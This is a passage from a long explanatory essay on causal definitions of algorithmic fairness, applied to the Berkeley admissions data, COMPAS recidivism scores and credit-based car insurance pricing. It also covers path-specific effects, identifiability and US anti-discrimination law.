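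The case for barring the pathway begins with doubts about how freely applicants chose their departments. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell shared these doubts. They cleared the admissions committees but blamed earlier stages of education, and they noted that the departments that were easier to enter tended to require more undergraduate mathematics. A girl whose school steers her away from mathematics at fifteen is unlikely to have the preparation for graduate engineering at twenty-two.

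Some of the discouragement may have come from universities. Berkeley's *Report of the Subcommittee on the Status of Academic Women* (1970) concluded that the university was discriminating against women, "consciously or not", and cited how few of them held academic posts. At the University of Chicago, a professor told a graduate student who came to see him about her dissertation that any girl who got that far had to be "a kook". This is evidence that women met discouragement, but it doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have applied to different departments.

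The free choice argument also covers only the arrow from sex to department. The arrow from department to admission depends on how many places each department has for its applicants, and the university has a large say in that. Applicants' preference for history over physics doesn't explain why history should have fewer places per applicant. If all six departments had admitted 39% of their applicants, the average, it would not have mattered where women applied. Instead, department A admitted 64% and department F admitted 6%. The university may have had good reasons for the difference, such as laboratory space or research grants. Griggs concerned jobs rather than student places, but by its reasoning the university would have had to prove those reasons. The difference in places per applicant seems a better argument for barring the pathway than discouragement at school, because the university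 could change it.

### Resolving variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) uses the Berkeley case to introduce two terms. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if it is not resolving and a pathway leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable.

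If department choice is a resolving variable, admission exhibits unresolved discrimination only if there is a direct arrow from sex to admission. If it isn't, the pathway through department is enough to count as unresolved discrimination. The definition depends on whether a pathway exists, not on the size of its effect.

This definition bars every pathway unless somebody justifies it, which Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint. Their benevolent viewpoint permits every pathway unless it runs through a proxy, such as a name. Under the skeptic viewpoint, the burden would be on Berkeley to defend its reliance on department choice, whereas under the benevolent one its critics would have to show what was wrong with it.

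Neither viewpoint settles which variables deserve the label. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, says that labelling requires "deliberate judgment calls" that depend on context. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has made those calls, no test that uses only observed data can reliably detect unresolved discrimination in every case.

Treating department choice as a resolving variable also permits every influence on that choice, whether a woman chose history because she preferred it or because a physics professor told her not to bother applying. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that judging each pathway separately would be more thorough, but they call it "tedious in practice".

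### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues define, permits no pathway from the protected attribute at all. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to the other group, including everything about the applicant that would have changed as a result. Let X be sex, M the mediators and Y the decision. For an applicant with X = x and M = m, the definition requires that

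$$P(Y(1) = y \mid X = x, M = m) = P(Y(0) = y \mid X = x, M = m)$$

for every possible decision y. Checking this takes three steps. The analyst uses the applicant's record to infer the background factors behind it, then changes the applicant's sex, and finally recalculates the mediators and the decision with the same background factors.

Suppose discouragement at school leads every woman to take one year less of mathematics than she otherwise would, and a department admits anyone with at least three years. Ana has two years, so the department rejects her. The analyst infers that if Ana had been a man with the same background, she would have had three years and the department would have admitted her. The rule therefore fails the test. To pass, the department could add one year to every woman's record, but then it would be using sex as an input.

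Similarly, Kusner and colleagues prove that in a simple linear model, a prediction based only on a variable that the protected attribute affects is not counterfactually fair. A prediction that also uses the attribute can be, because it can cancel the attribute's effect. Leaving sex out of the file can therefore make a decision less fair by this definition. However, an employer who adjusted women's test scores this way would violate the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

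A department could also satisfy the definition by using only information that sex doesn't affect. That might leave very little to use, since sex may influence grades, courses and the choice of department.

For Berkeley, Kusner and colleagues relax this strict standard to a path-dependent version, in which mediators on permitted pathways keep their actual values and only the barred pathways must make no difference to the decision. If department choice is permitted, an applicant to physics remains one when the analyst changes her sex. They give no evidence about why women applied where they did. Plečko and Bareinboim are more guarded, saying only that the use of department choice "might be deemed acceptable".

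### Whether sex is separate from its effects

All of these definitions treat sex and department choice as separate things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake. They criticize the assumption of modularity, which is that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others. Path-specific effects depend on this assumption because defining them requires switching on some pathways while keeping others off.

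Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Sunday Mass, the Pope's authority and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so it is unclear what would be left to measure if someone tried to separate the effect of being Catholic from the effects of these things. The relation is constitutive rather than causal, just as August is part of summer and doesn't cause it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but on this view, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing if nobody went to Mass or believed in the resurrection.

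They say the same of sex. Being a woman in a particular society partly means being expected to study some subjects and not others. They call math "a male-y thing". If as many women as men applied to mathematics departments, being a woman would mean something different, and an admissions committee might react to it differently.

Their argument also concerns why discrimination is wrong. Imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it isn't wrong in the particular way that rejecting women is, because society doesn't steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics or treat them as a lower class. The direct pathway from sex to admission is especially objectionable because of the social facts that the graph shows as separate effects of sex. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual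 Causal Thinking*, concludes more broadly that the counterfactual model of discrimination "is wrong". Calling an act discriminatory both describes and judges it, so Kohler-Hausmann wants an account of what the social category is and a moral theory of how to treat people given what it is.

The earlobe example is persuasive about why discrimination is wrong, but it doesn't show that the direct effect can't be measured. A café's refusal to serve a black customer may be wrong largely because of a history of segregation, but we can still find out whether the café would have served a white customer.

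Modularity does fail at Berkeley, though, for the more ordinary reason that places are limited, so a department's admission rate depends on how many people apply. If women had applied to departments in the same proportions as men, department A would have received about 1,390 applications instead of 933. With the same 600 or so places, it would have admitted 43% of applicants rather than 64%. If every department had also admitted men and women at equal rates, the overall admission rate would have been 39% for both sexes, which is lower than the men's actual rate. The indirect effect of 14 points is therefore a reasonable estimate for one woman who applies where men typically do, but not for all women doing so at once.

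Phenomenal World (2019) considers whether path-specific methods could answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection, since they count both the direct effect of race and its effects through other attributes. This helps with the complaint that causal methods capture only the last decision in a long history, but not with the complaint about modularity, because an analyst must still separate the pathways before permitting some and barring others.

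### Changing what the committee perceives

A common reply is that it is enough to change what the decision-maker believes about an applicant's race or sex, without changing the race or sex itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned white-sounding or black-sounding names. The names affected how often employers called back. The researchers had first surveyed people about the names and dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because respondents didn't perceive them that way.

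Weinberger proposes that the name matters as a signal of race. The experimenter changes it to one the applicant would plausibly have had if they were of another race, while the applicant's race stays the same. Likewise, one could test whether buyers pay for authenticity by offering them a genuine painting labelled as a forgery. This test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention. Another study compared police traffic stops by day and by night, on the assumption that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. Weinberger concludes that race can be socially constructed and still be open to this kind of test.

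In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that perceiving someone's race changes how one perceives everything else about them. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two people, one black and one white, were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location unsurprising for the black person and odd for the white one, so giving both files the same location makes the two people differ in how unusual they seem. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't reject such experiments, but they want researchers to say which similarities ought to entitle people to equal treatment, and why.

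Suppose researchers had sent Berkeley's department A identical applications under men's and women's names, and the committee had admitted more of the women. The committee might have been favouring women, or it might have reasoned that a woman with the same record had overcome more obstacles to get it. The experiment would measure the difference in admissions, but someone would still have to decide whether the committee may reason that way. If the committee had instead admitted fewer of the women because it thought women didn't belong in the subject, almost anyone could object without a theory of social categories. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point therefore matters most when the decision-maker has an arguable reason for treating matching files differently.

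Like any name-swapping experiment, the one at Berkeley would test only the direct pathway. The committee's perception of a woman's sex can't explain why she applied to a particular department. To learn why, researchers would have to study the teachers and advisers who had talked to her about mathematics years earlier.

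## Recidivism scores: building permitted pathways into a model

The Berkeley researchers judged decisions that committees had already made. A developer can instead build a list of permitted pathways into a model before it makes any predictions. Researchers have tried this on data about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on the risk of reoffending, using information that includes criminal history, family history and social status.

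The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 11,000 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The data also include each person's age, sex, race and prior convictions, and whether they reoffended within two years. ProPublica found that COMPAS's errors differed between black and white defendants. According to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk score, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of the black defendants and 47.7% of the white defendants had received a low-risk score.

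Error rates don't show how race affects the scores. The disputed pathway runs through prior convictions, which depend both on what people did and on where the police looked. Suppose 20 of the 100 men on each of two streets carry drugs, and the police search half the men on one street but only a fifth on the other. The first street will have about 10 convictions and the second about 4, although the men behaved alike. Plečko and Bareinboim give bias in policing and criminal justice as their reason for drawing an arrow from race to prior convictions.

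The Broward data contain only the number of convictions, so nobody can permit the part of this pathway that runs through conduct while barring the part that runs through policing. The outcome also mixes conduct with policing, because courts learn that someone has reoffended only if the police catch them. A model that predicts recorded reoffending therefore partly predicts policing.

### Holding a barred effect near zero

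Nabi and Shpitser permitted the pathway through prior convictions "for illustration" and barred only the direct pathway from race to the prediction. Their method starts by writing the barred effect as a quantity that a computer can calculate from the data. Let X be 1 for black defendants and 0 for white ones, m the number of prior convictions, c age and sex, and Y reoffending. The average direct effect is:

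$$\sum_{m,c} \big[E(Y \mid X=1, m, c) - E(Y \mid X=0, m, c)\big]\; P(m \mid X=0, c)\; P(c)$$

The direct effect is the average difference in predicted reoffending rates between black and white defendants with the same record, age and sex, weighted by how common each record is among white defendants. Suppose 70% of white defendants have few convictions and 30% have many. Among defendants with few convictions, the model predicts that 35% of black defendants and 30% of white defendants will reoffend. Among those with many, it predicts 60% for both groups. The direct effect is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 percentage points.

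Developers normally fit a model by choosing the settings θ that make the recorded data most probable. Nabi and Shpitser do the same but reject any settings that give too large a barred effect:

$$\text{maximise } L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.95 \le \text{barred effect}(\theta) \le 1.05$$

Here L(θ) is the probability of the data under those settings. The effect is a ratio of odds, so a value of 1 means no effect. An unconstrained model had a direct effect of 1.3 and predicted reoffending correctly for 67.8% of defendants. The constraint reduced its accuracy to 66.4%, while deleting race from the model reduced it to 64.0%.

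The constrained model describes an imaginary world without the barred effect, but new defendants come from the real world, and their records may carry the influence that the developer wants to exclude. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls this a key difficulty. To address it, Nabi and Shpitser ignore part of what they know about each person and instead use an average from the imaginary world.

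This can discard a lot of information. In census data on 48,842 people, Nabi and Shpitser predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and barred the direct pathway from sex and every pathway through marital status. Before the constraint, the barred effect was an odds ratio of 3.16. Under the constraint, the model could use only sex, age and nationality, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, no better than giving the same answer for everybody, which is right about 75% of the time. Deleting sex from the data instead left accuracy at 82% but did not remove the barred effect.

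Nabi and Shpitser also tried to measure the direct effect of race on Northpointe's own score. They lacked the company's formula and some of its inputs, so they built an imitation from prior convictions, age and sex. They estimated that being black multiplied the odds of a high score by 2.1 along the direct pathway, and called Northpointe's model "severely discriminatory". But Northpointe's model doesn't use race. In this analysis, "direct" covers every pathway that doesn't run through a recorded mediator, so the effect may have come through answers about family history or social status, and nobody had considered whether to permit those pathways.

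The constraint also depends on measuring the effect correctly. In a simulation, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used the wrong equation for the outcome. The fitted model seemed to keep the direct effect between −0.5 and 0.5, but a more robust estimate put it at 3.07, about the same as before the constraint.

Even a correct measurement of a pathway's effect gives only the average. Suppose 60% of black defendants get a low score, and 60% would still get one if the direct pathway treated them as white. This could mean that nobody's score depends on that pathway, or that 40% lose a low score because of it and a different 40% gain one. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of people whom a pathway harms can be bounded but not calculated exactly, even from a randomised experiment. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of offsetting in Connecticut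 v. Teal, so an average of zero may not satisfy a court.

### Correcting each person's record

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) try to keep the information that averaging discards. They remove from each feature only the part that came through a barred pathway, in order to meet a path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness.

Suppose we bar the pathway through prior convictions as well as the direct one. Let M be the number of convictions, U everything about a defendant's record that has nothing to do with race, and Y a risk score:

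$$M = 2 + 1.5X + U$$

$$Y = 10 + 4M + 3X$$

A black defendant with 5 convictions scores 10 + 20 + 3 = 33. To correct the score, we first find U = 5 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5. Setting X to 0 then gives 3.5 convictions and a score of 10 + 14 = 24. The same correction lowers the score of a black defendant with 10 convictions from 53 to 44. The two defendants remain 20 points apart because their own records differ, whereas Nabi and Shpitser's averaging would give them the same prediction if they were the same age and sex.

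The correction depends on how accurate the equations are. If race affects young men's records more than older men's, but the equation uses one effect for all ages, the difference ends up in U, and race still partly influences the corrected record. Chiappa and Gillam therefore use more flexible equations and penalise the model during training if U differs between the two groups.

On the census data, with the same pathways barred as in Nabi and Shpitser, the uncorrected model was right 82.9% of the time. The corrected model was right 80.2% of the time soon after the penalty began and 79.4% after longer training. With too much training, its accuracy dropped to 74%, the same as giving everybody the same answer. On data about 1,000 German loan applicants, both versions were 76% accurate. Chiappa and Gillam did not test COMPAS.

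Both methods generally need a person's race or sex to make a prediction. In criminal courts, this requirement may be harder to accept than the loss of accuracy, and in hiring it could violate the ban on adjusting test scores by race.

### When the data can give an answer

Neither method can guarantee to remove an effect unless it is identified, meaning that the data and the causal graph together allow only one value for it. Yan and colleagues list the usual assumptions for identification. For COMPAS, each defendant's recorded outcome must be the one that goes with their actual race and record. The data must also include comparable black and white defendants for the records that matter, and the variables on the pathways must have no unrecorded common cause.

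The last assumption is doubtful here. Heavy policing in a neighbourhood leads to more convictions among its residents and also makes them more likely to be caught if they reoffend. If the data don't record neighbourhood, even the direct effect of race isn't identified. The assumption also covers what would happen to the same person under different races. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) calls this an assumption of independence across counterfactual worlds. No experiment can check it, because one person can't be put in both worlds.

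Some effects are impossible to calculate even when the data record every variable. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In the paper's graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which lowers the chance of survival. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, which also affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. We would then have to treat pneumonia as present when calculating its own effect on survival, but as absent when calculating how many antibiotics the patient takes. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness because, as *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) puts it, it "changes the story" between one pathway and another.

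Prior convictions can also be a recanting witness. Suppose 30% of white defendants and 50% of black defendants have a record, and prosecutors bring a serious charge against everyone with a record. The risk score adds 10 points if a defendant has a record, a serious charge or both. A committee permits the pathway from race through the record directly to the score, but bars the pathway from race through the record and then the charge to the score.

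To measure the barred pathway, we need each person's score with the record they would have had if white and the charge they would have faced if black. The same data fit two cases in which the barred effect differs. If everyone who would have a record as a white person would also have one as a black person, 50% of people get the extra points, compared with 30% when everything is as if they were white, so the effect is 2 points. If the two sets of people don't overlap at all, 80% get the extra points and the effect is 5 points.

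*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that, if there are no hidden variables, an effect is identified exactly when it has no recanting witness. A committee can therefore permit or bar each arrow that leaves the protected attribute, but it can't permit one branch and bar another further along the same pathway. The college admissions example breaks this rule by permitting preparation but barring coaching, because educational opportunity is a recanting witness. Race would have separate arrows to conduct and policing, so a committee could permit one and bar the other, but the Broward data record neither conduct nor policing.

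One way around the problem is to replace a defendant's own record with that of a randomly chosen person, the "recanting twin". In the example, this means giving each person a random record at the white rate. Then 65% would get the extra points with charges at the black rate, and 51% with charges at the white rate. The effect is 1.4 points, lower than either of the possible true answers. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, ran simulations in which a pathway could help some people and hurt others. Depending on the scenario, the recanting-twin effect had the wrong sign in 5% to 43% of cases, and ranking pathways by this effect gave the wrong order in 15% to 56%. The recanting-twin effect and the true effect agree in simple linear models where the mediators don't interact.

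As alternatives, Nabi and Shpitser suggest collecting the missing data, settling for upper and lower limits on the effect, or constraining a larger bundle of pathways that includes the barred one. The last option works only if all the effects in the bundle go in the same direction. They object to deleting arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identified, calling this "redefining success". *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies upper and lower limits to COMPAS and reports evidence of racial bias through a spurious path, meaning an association with race that isn't an effect of race.

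### Direct, indirect and confounded parts

Plečko and Bareinboim's framework counts these associations alongside the effects of race. They treat age and sex as confounders, and they treat juvenile offences, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge as mediators. With Ŷ as the prediction, X as 1 for non-white defendants and 0 for white ones, and M as the mediators, the gap between the groups has three parts:

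$$\text{direct} = E[\hat{Y}(1, M(0)) - \hat{Y}(0) \mid X=0]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[\hat{Y}(1) - \hat{Y}(1, M(0)) \mid X=0]$$

$$\text{confounded} = E[\hat{Y}(1) \mid X=1] - E[\hat{Y}(1) \mid X=0]$$

The direct and indirect parts show what would change for white defendants if they were non-white. The confounded part compares the two groups as if everyone were non-white, so it captures differences in age and sex. The parts always add up to the whole gap because each begins where another ends. In percentage points, with positive numbers meaning a higher risk for non-white defendants, the results for Broward County were:

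| | Recorded reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 | 6.00 | −0.72 |
| Indirect | 5.06 | 7.73 | 0.25 |
| Confounded | 3.17 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Total gap | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

The gap in Northpointe's predictions was more than twice the gap in recorded reoffending. Plečko and Bareinboim then test each part against the business-necessity set. Their rule is:

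$$\text{barred pathway: effect on } \hat{Y} = 0$$

$$\text{permitted pathway: effect on } \hat{Y} = \text{effect on } Y$$

Nabi and Shpitser, like Chiappa and Gillam, don't limit the size of permitted effects. Plečko and Bareinboim limit them to the size of the effect on the real outcome, so a developer can't exaggerate a difference just because it arises through a permitted pathway.

Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that bars the direct and indirect pathways and permits the use of age and sex. Northpointe's predictions fail on both barred pathways. They pass on the confounded part, because the difference between 3.75 and 3.17 could easily be due to chance. Plečko and Bareinboim's adjusted predictions, which remove the two barred effects, pass on all three.

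Even if the court had permitted prior convictions and the other mediators, Northpointe might still have had a problem, because its indirect effect was 7.73 points, compared with 5.06 for recorded reoffending, and the margins of error barely overlap. But this part of the rule judges predictions against recorded reoffending. If heavier policing inflates the records of non-white defendants, a prediction can match those records perfectly and still pass on the effects of policing.

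The same rule explains why different business-necessity sets lead to statistical or predictive parity. The most accurate predictor that uses all the data satisfies predictive parity, since it captures every difference that helps to predict the outcome. Statistical parity requires a predictor to capture no difference between the groups, so no predictor can satisfy both unless the groups have the same outcomes. When Plečko and Bareinboim adjusted the COMPAS data for four sets, permitting nothing gave the smallest gap between groups but the worst predictive parity. Permitting both the mediators and the confounders gave the largest gap and the best predictive parity. Permitting age and sex made little difference.

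### Weak and strong business necessity

Decisions often turn a probability into a yes or a no, which can greatly enlarge a small difference. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company that used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. It trains a model that knows only each applicant's sex, and the model gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

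They call the change that the cut-off makes to a person's score the margin complement. For a score S and a cut-off t, it is:

$$\text{margin complement} = \begin{cases} 1 - S & \text{if } S \ge t \\ -S & \text{if } S < t \end{cases}$$

It is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, which accounts for the extra 98 points. Under weak business necessity, a permitted pathway may affect the score as much as it affects the real outcome, but the cut-off may not add to the effect. Under strong business necessity, the cut-off may add any amount. If the pathway is barred, neither the score nor the cut-off may transmit any effect.

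Weak necessity can be difficult to apply. The company in the example could keep the gap at 2 points by holding a lottery with different odds for men and women, but that would use sex directly. Collecting information that distinguishes good applicants from bad ones would be better.

Plecko and Bareinboim also apply this test to COMPAS, with a cut-off at a 50% chance of reoffending. Before the cut-off was applied, the indirect effect on Northpointe's score was smaller than the effect on recorded reoffending, so it raised no concern. The cut-off had a marked effect along all three pathways. This may explain why the indirect effect in the earlier figures was larger for Northpointe's predictions than for reoffending.

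### What it costs to bar a pathway

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much accuracy a developer loses by barring each pathway. They call this the path-specific excess loss:

$$\text{excess loss} = \text{error of the best model after barring} - \text{error before}$$

Suppose half of a company's applicants have X = 1 and the rest have X = 0. A mediator W equals X plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is 2X + 3W plus unpredictable noise. The best model predicts 2X + 3W, which gives an average gap of 5 between the groups. If the company bars the direct pathway from X to the outcome, the model predicts 3W and the gap falls to 3. Its predictions are now 2 too low on average for applicants with X = 1, so its mean squared error rises by 2² ÷ 2 = 2.

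If the company also bars the pathway through W, a linear model can't use either variable. The gap disappears, but the squared error rises by another 19.5. (Plečko and Bareinboim's printed formula gives 16.5 because it leaves out a factor of 2 when expanding a square.) Barring the direct pathway removes 1 point of the gap for each unit of extra error, while barring the pathway through W removes only about 0.15 points.

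Much of the increase in squared error comes from the way the model removes the effect. Chiappa and Gillam would subtract X from W and keep the random part, which is unrelated to the protected attribute. Squared error would then rise by a total of 12.5 instead of 21.5. Plečko and Bareinboim's definition doesn't allow this, because it requires the direct and indirect effects to each be zero, and in the corrected model a direct effect of −3 cancels an indirect effect of 3.

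The accuracy lost by barring a pathway also depends on which others the developer has already barred. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average the loss over all six orders in which a developer could bar the direct, indirect and confounded parts. They tried this on 2018 census data about government employees' salaries, with sex as the protected attribute. Barring the indirect pathway, through family status, education and work, reduced accuracy the most. Barring the direct pathway reduced the gap between the sexes most for each unit of accuracy lost, so the hypothetical government team in the example barred only that one.

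### How well this translates into law

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude from their first COMPAS test that Northpointe's predictions "violate the legal doctrines of fairness". Title VII's business necessity test applies to employers, so it wouldn't decide whether a court may use a risk score before trial. It would apply if an employer used a similar score to reject job applicants with criminal records.

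Even then, a direct effect in the data would not prove disparate treatment. Plečko and Bareinboim say that the 6-point direct effect clearly violates that doctrine, but it may come from inputs missing from the dataset, as may Nabi and Shpitser's estimate. An employer who adopted such a score without meaning to discriminate would be more likely to face a disparate impact claim.

The causal test starts only after someone has decided what the employer in a disparate impact case must prove. In Plečko and Bareinboim's 2023 paper, a hypothetical court bars the pathway through prior convictions, while another in *Mind the Gap* permits it. Neither court hears evidence or gives a reason, and Plečko and Bareinboim describe the first court's choice of set as arbitrary. A real court would want to know whether convictions predict job performance, and how recent or serious a conviction must be to matter.

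The details of an employer's rule are hard to express as a list of pathways. One employer might reject anyone with a recent fraud conviction, while another rejects anyone ever convicted of anything. Both use the pathway from race through convictions to hiring, but the first may be able to justify its rule for a job in accounts, while the second probably can't. Courts judge the particular practice, so they can reach different verdicts on the same pathway. They could also accept a test but reject its pass mark. The distinction between weak and strong business necessity is useful because it separates the score from the cut-off, and an employer might have to justify both.

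The framework is closer to the law than most causal definitions of fairness in how it treats confounding, because it requires someone to decide whether to permit differences that come from age or neighbourhood.

Excess loss is also relevant to the worker's search for a less discriminatory alternative, but it covers only models that use the same data, and the best alternative may be a work sample or a structured interview. It also measures the accuracy lost by removing an effect completely, while the law requires only a smaller disparity. Excess loss is never negative, because a constraint can't make the best possible model more accurate. If any loss of accuracy proved business necessity, an employer could defend almost every pathway that improved its predictions, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy the job needs.

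*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* also gets the burden of proof wrong. Plečko and Bareinboim, citing a 1993 appeals court case against a county school board, write that to argue business necessity, the plaintiff must show that no less discriminatory practice achieves the same utility. Showing this would help the employer, who must prove business necessity under Title VII. The worker answers by proving that a suitable alternative does exist.

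Suppose an employer used a model like the ones for the census data and defended it with Nabi and Shpitser's result, in which barring the pathways cut accuracy from 82% to 72%. The employer would not have to show that every other method lost as much accuracy. The worker would have to find a more accurate one, and could offer Chiappa and Gillam's correction, which barred the same pathways and was still right about 80% of the time. The court would then have to decide whether 80% accuracy serves the employer as well as 83%.

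## Car insurance and credit history: when a rating factor is a proxy

Employers usually defend a pathway by arguing that it helps to predict who will do the job well, and US car insurers have made a similar argument about credit history since the mid-1990s. A credit-based insurance score is a number that summarises a customer's late payments, bankruptcies, debts, recent applications for credit and length of credit history. Insurers use it to predict how much the customer will cost them in claims, rather than whether the customer will pay the bill, and they set prices accordingly. By 2007 all the major car insurers used these scores in some way, according to the FTC's report to Congress, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007).

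The disputed pathway runs from race to credit history to the price. Insurers' models didn't include race, but critics suspected that credit-based scores were a proxy for it.

### What the FTC found in 2007

Congress ordered the study in 2003. The FTC combined insurers' policy records with data on race and ethnicity from the Social Security Administration. It found that 26% of African Americans were in the lowest tenth of scores and only 3% in the highest tenth. Using the scores therefore raised average predicted risk by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, while lowering it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians.

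The scores did predict claims. But African Americans also had higher claims than white customers who were similar on the other rating factors, by 43% for collision cover. A model that omits race can attribute some of this difference to anything that correlates with race, including credit scores. To measure this, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model and checked how much weaker the scores became. The figures below show how much customers in the lowest tenth of scores cost, as a multiple of the cost of those in the highest tenth:

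| Type of cover | Without race and income | With race and income |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to other people | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision damage | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Theft and other damage | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The FTC found no proxy effect for a fourth type, damage to other people's property. Across all types, the increase in predicted risk fell from 10% to 8.9% for African Americans and from 4.2% to 3.5% for Hispanics. The FTC took the differences, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, as the size of the proxy effect. Scores also predicted claims within each racial group, which they could not do if they were only a proxy for race.

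The large drop for theft cover may have an innocent explanation. African Americans and Hispanics are more often victims of car theft, and the FTC based its measure of local risk on accidents, not thefts. Race may have been a proxy for living in a theft-prone neighbourhood, while credit scores were a proxy for race.

The FTC concluded that scores had little effect as a proxy, which is a fair reading of its figures but doesn't address 8.9 of the 10 points. Those points arise because African Americans have lower scores on average, and people of any race with lower scores cost insurers more. A proxy test can't show whether those points are acceptable, because that depends on whether insurers may use credit history at all.

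The FTC also couldn't establish why credit history predicts claims. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and its allies objected that if insurers needn't show a connection, they could price by hair colour. Insurers would reply that hair colour doesn't predict claims. David Snyder of the American Insurance Association argues in PropertyCasualty360's *FTC Sees Credit Scoring as Valid Tool* (2007) that scores reduce how much low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones, so most customers pay less.

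The FTC also looked for a less discriminatory alternative. It built one score using only white customers' data, another that controlled for race, and a third that gave less weight to items with large racial differences. None of these scores narrowed the gap between racial groups while still predicting claims well, though the FTC said someone else might find one that did. The commissioners voted 4 to 1 to issue the report (FTC, 2007).

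There is little later evidence. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) cites a 2017 study in which one insurer's credit scores did not act as a proxy for income, but that finding doesn't establish whether credit scores act as a proxy for race. The FTC's figure of 1.1 points is based on scores from about twenty years ago and may not hold for the ones insurers use now.

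### What makes a factor a proxy

The oldest definition of proxy discrimination depends on motive. When laws in the mid-20th century forbade banks and insurers to discriminate by race, many firms instead refused to serve mostly black neighbourhoods, a practice that became known as redlining. Prince and Schwarcz call this intentional proxy discrimination. It is a form of disparate treatment because the firm excludes the neighbourhood for its racial make-up. An insurer that adopts credit scores only because they predict claims isn't discriminating by proxy under this definition.

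Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, a firm commits proxy discrimination, whatever its motive, if a neutral factor disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because it correlates with the protected attribute. Suppose a life insurer's software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts early death because members are more likely to have cancer in the family, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It isn't a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are black, because it would predict deaths just as well among people of the same race. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince 2020) gives an example from car insurance, in which shopping at a men's clothing store predicts claims because it reveals the customer's sex.

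Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing the obvious proxies does little good, because software will find less obvious ones. They consider this inevitable where the protected attribute contains information the software can't get any other way, as with genes and disease. Where the attribute only stands in for something else an insurer could measure, better data can reduce the problem. This is probably true of race in car insurance, since the FTC could have replaced some of race's predictive power with a good map of car thefts.

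Kilbertus and colleagues begin with a label instead of a statistical test. Someone chooses a variable that the protected attribute affects, such as a name or a neighbourhood, and declares it a proxy that should not influence the decision. If V is the proxy and R the price, there is no proxy discrimination when

$$P(R \mid do(V = v)) = P(R \mid do(V = v')) \quad \text{for all } v, v'$$

Leaving the proxy out of the pricing formula may not be enough to stop it from affecting the price. Suppose living in a certain neighbourhood adds 2,000 miles to a person's driving each year, and an insurer charges $30 per thousand miles. The neighbourhood then adds $60 to the price even if the insurer never looks at addresses. Under the definition, an intervention on the proxy (written *do*) must not change the price, so the insurer has to look at addresses and take the $60 off. Customers still pay for the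 miles their neighbourhood doesn't account for.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) compares the wording that regulators use in Colorado and New York. Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a test in 2023 that, like the FTC's, fits a model with and without race. The regulator treats a change in the weight on a non-traditional factor as evidence that the factor may contribute to unfair discrimination. Under New York's 2024 proposal, insurers would have to find factors that "cause differences in outcomes for protected classes relative to control groups". They would also have to show that a factor doesn't "serve as a proxy for any protected classes" in a way that may lead to unfair discrimination. Huang and Hooker regard the two approaches as substantively aligned, but New York's first requirement seems broader, since a factor can cause a difference between groups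 without being a proxy.

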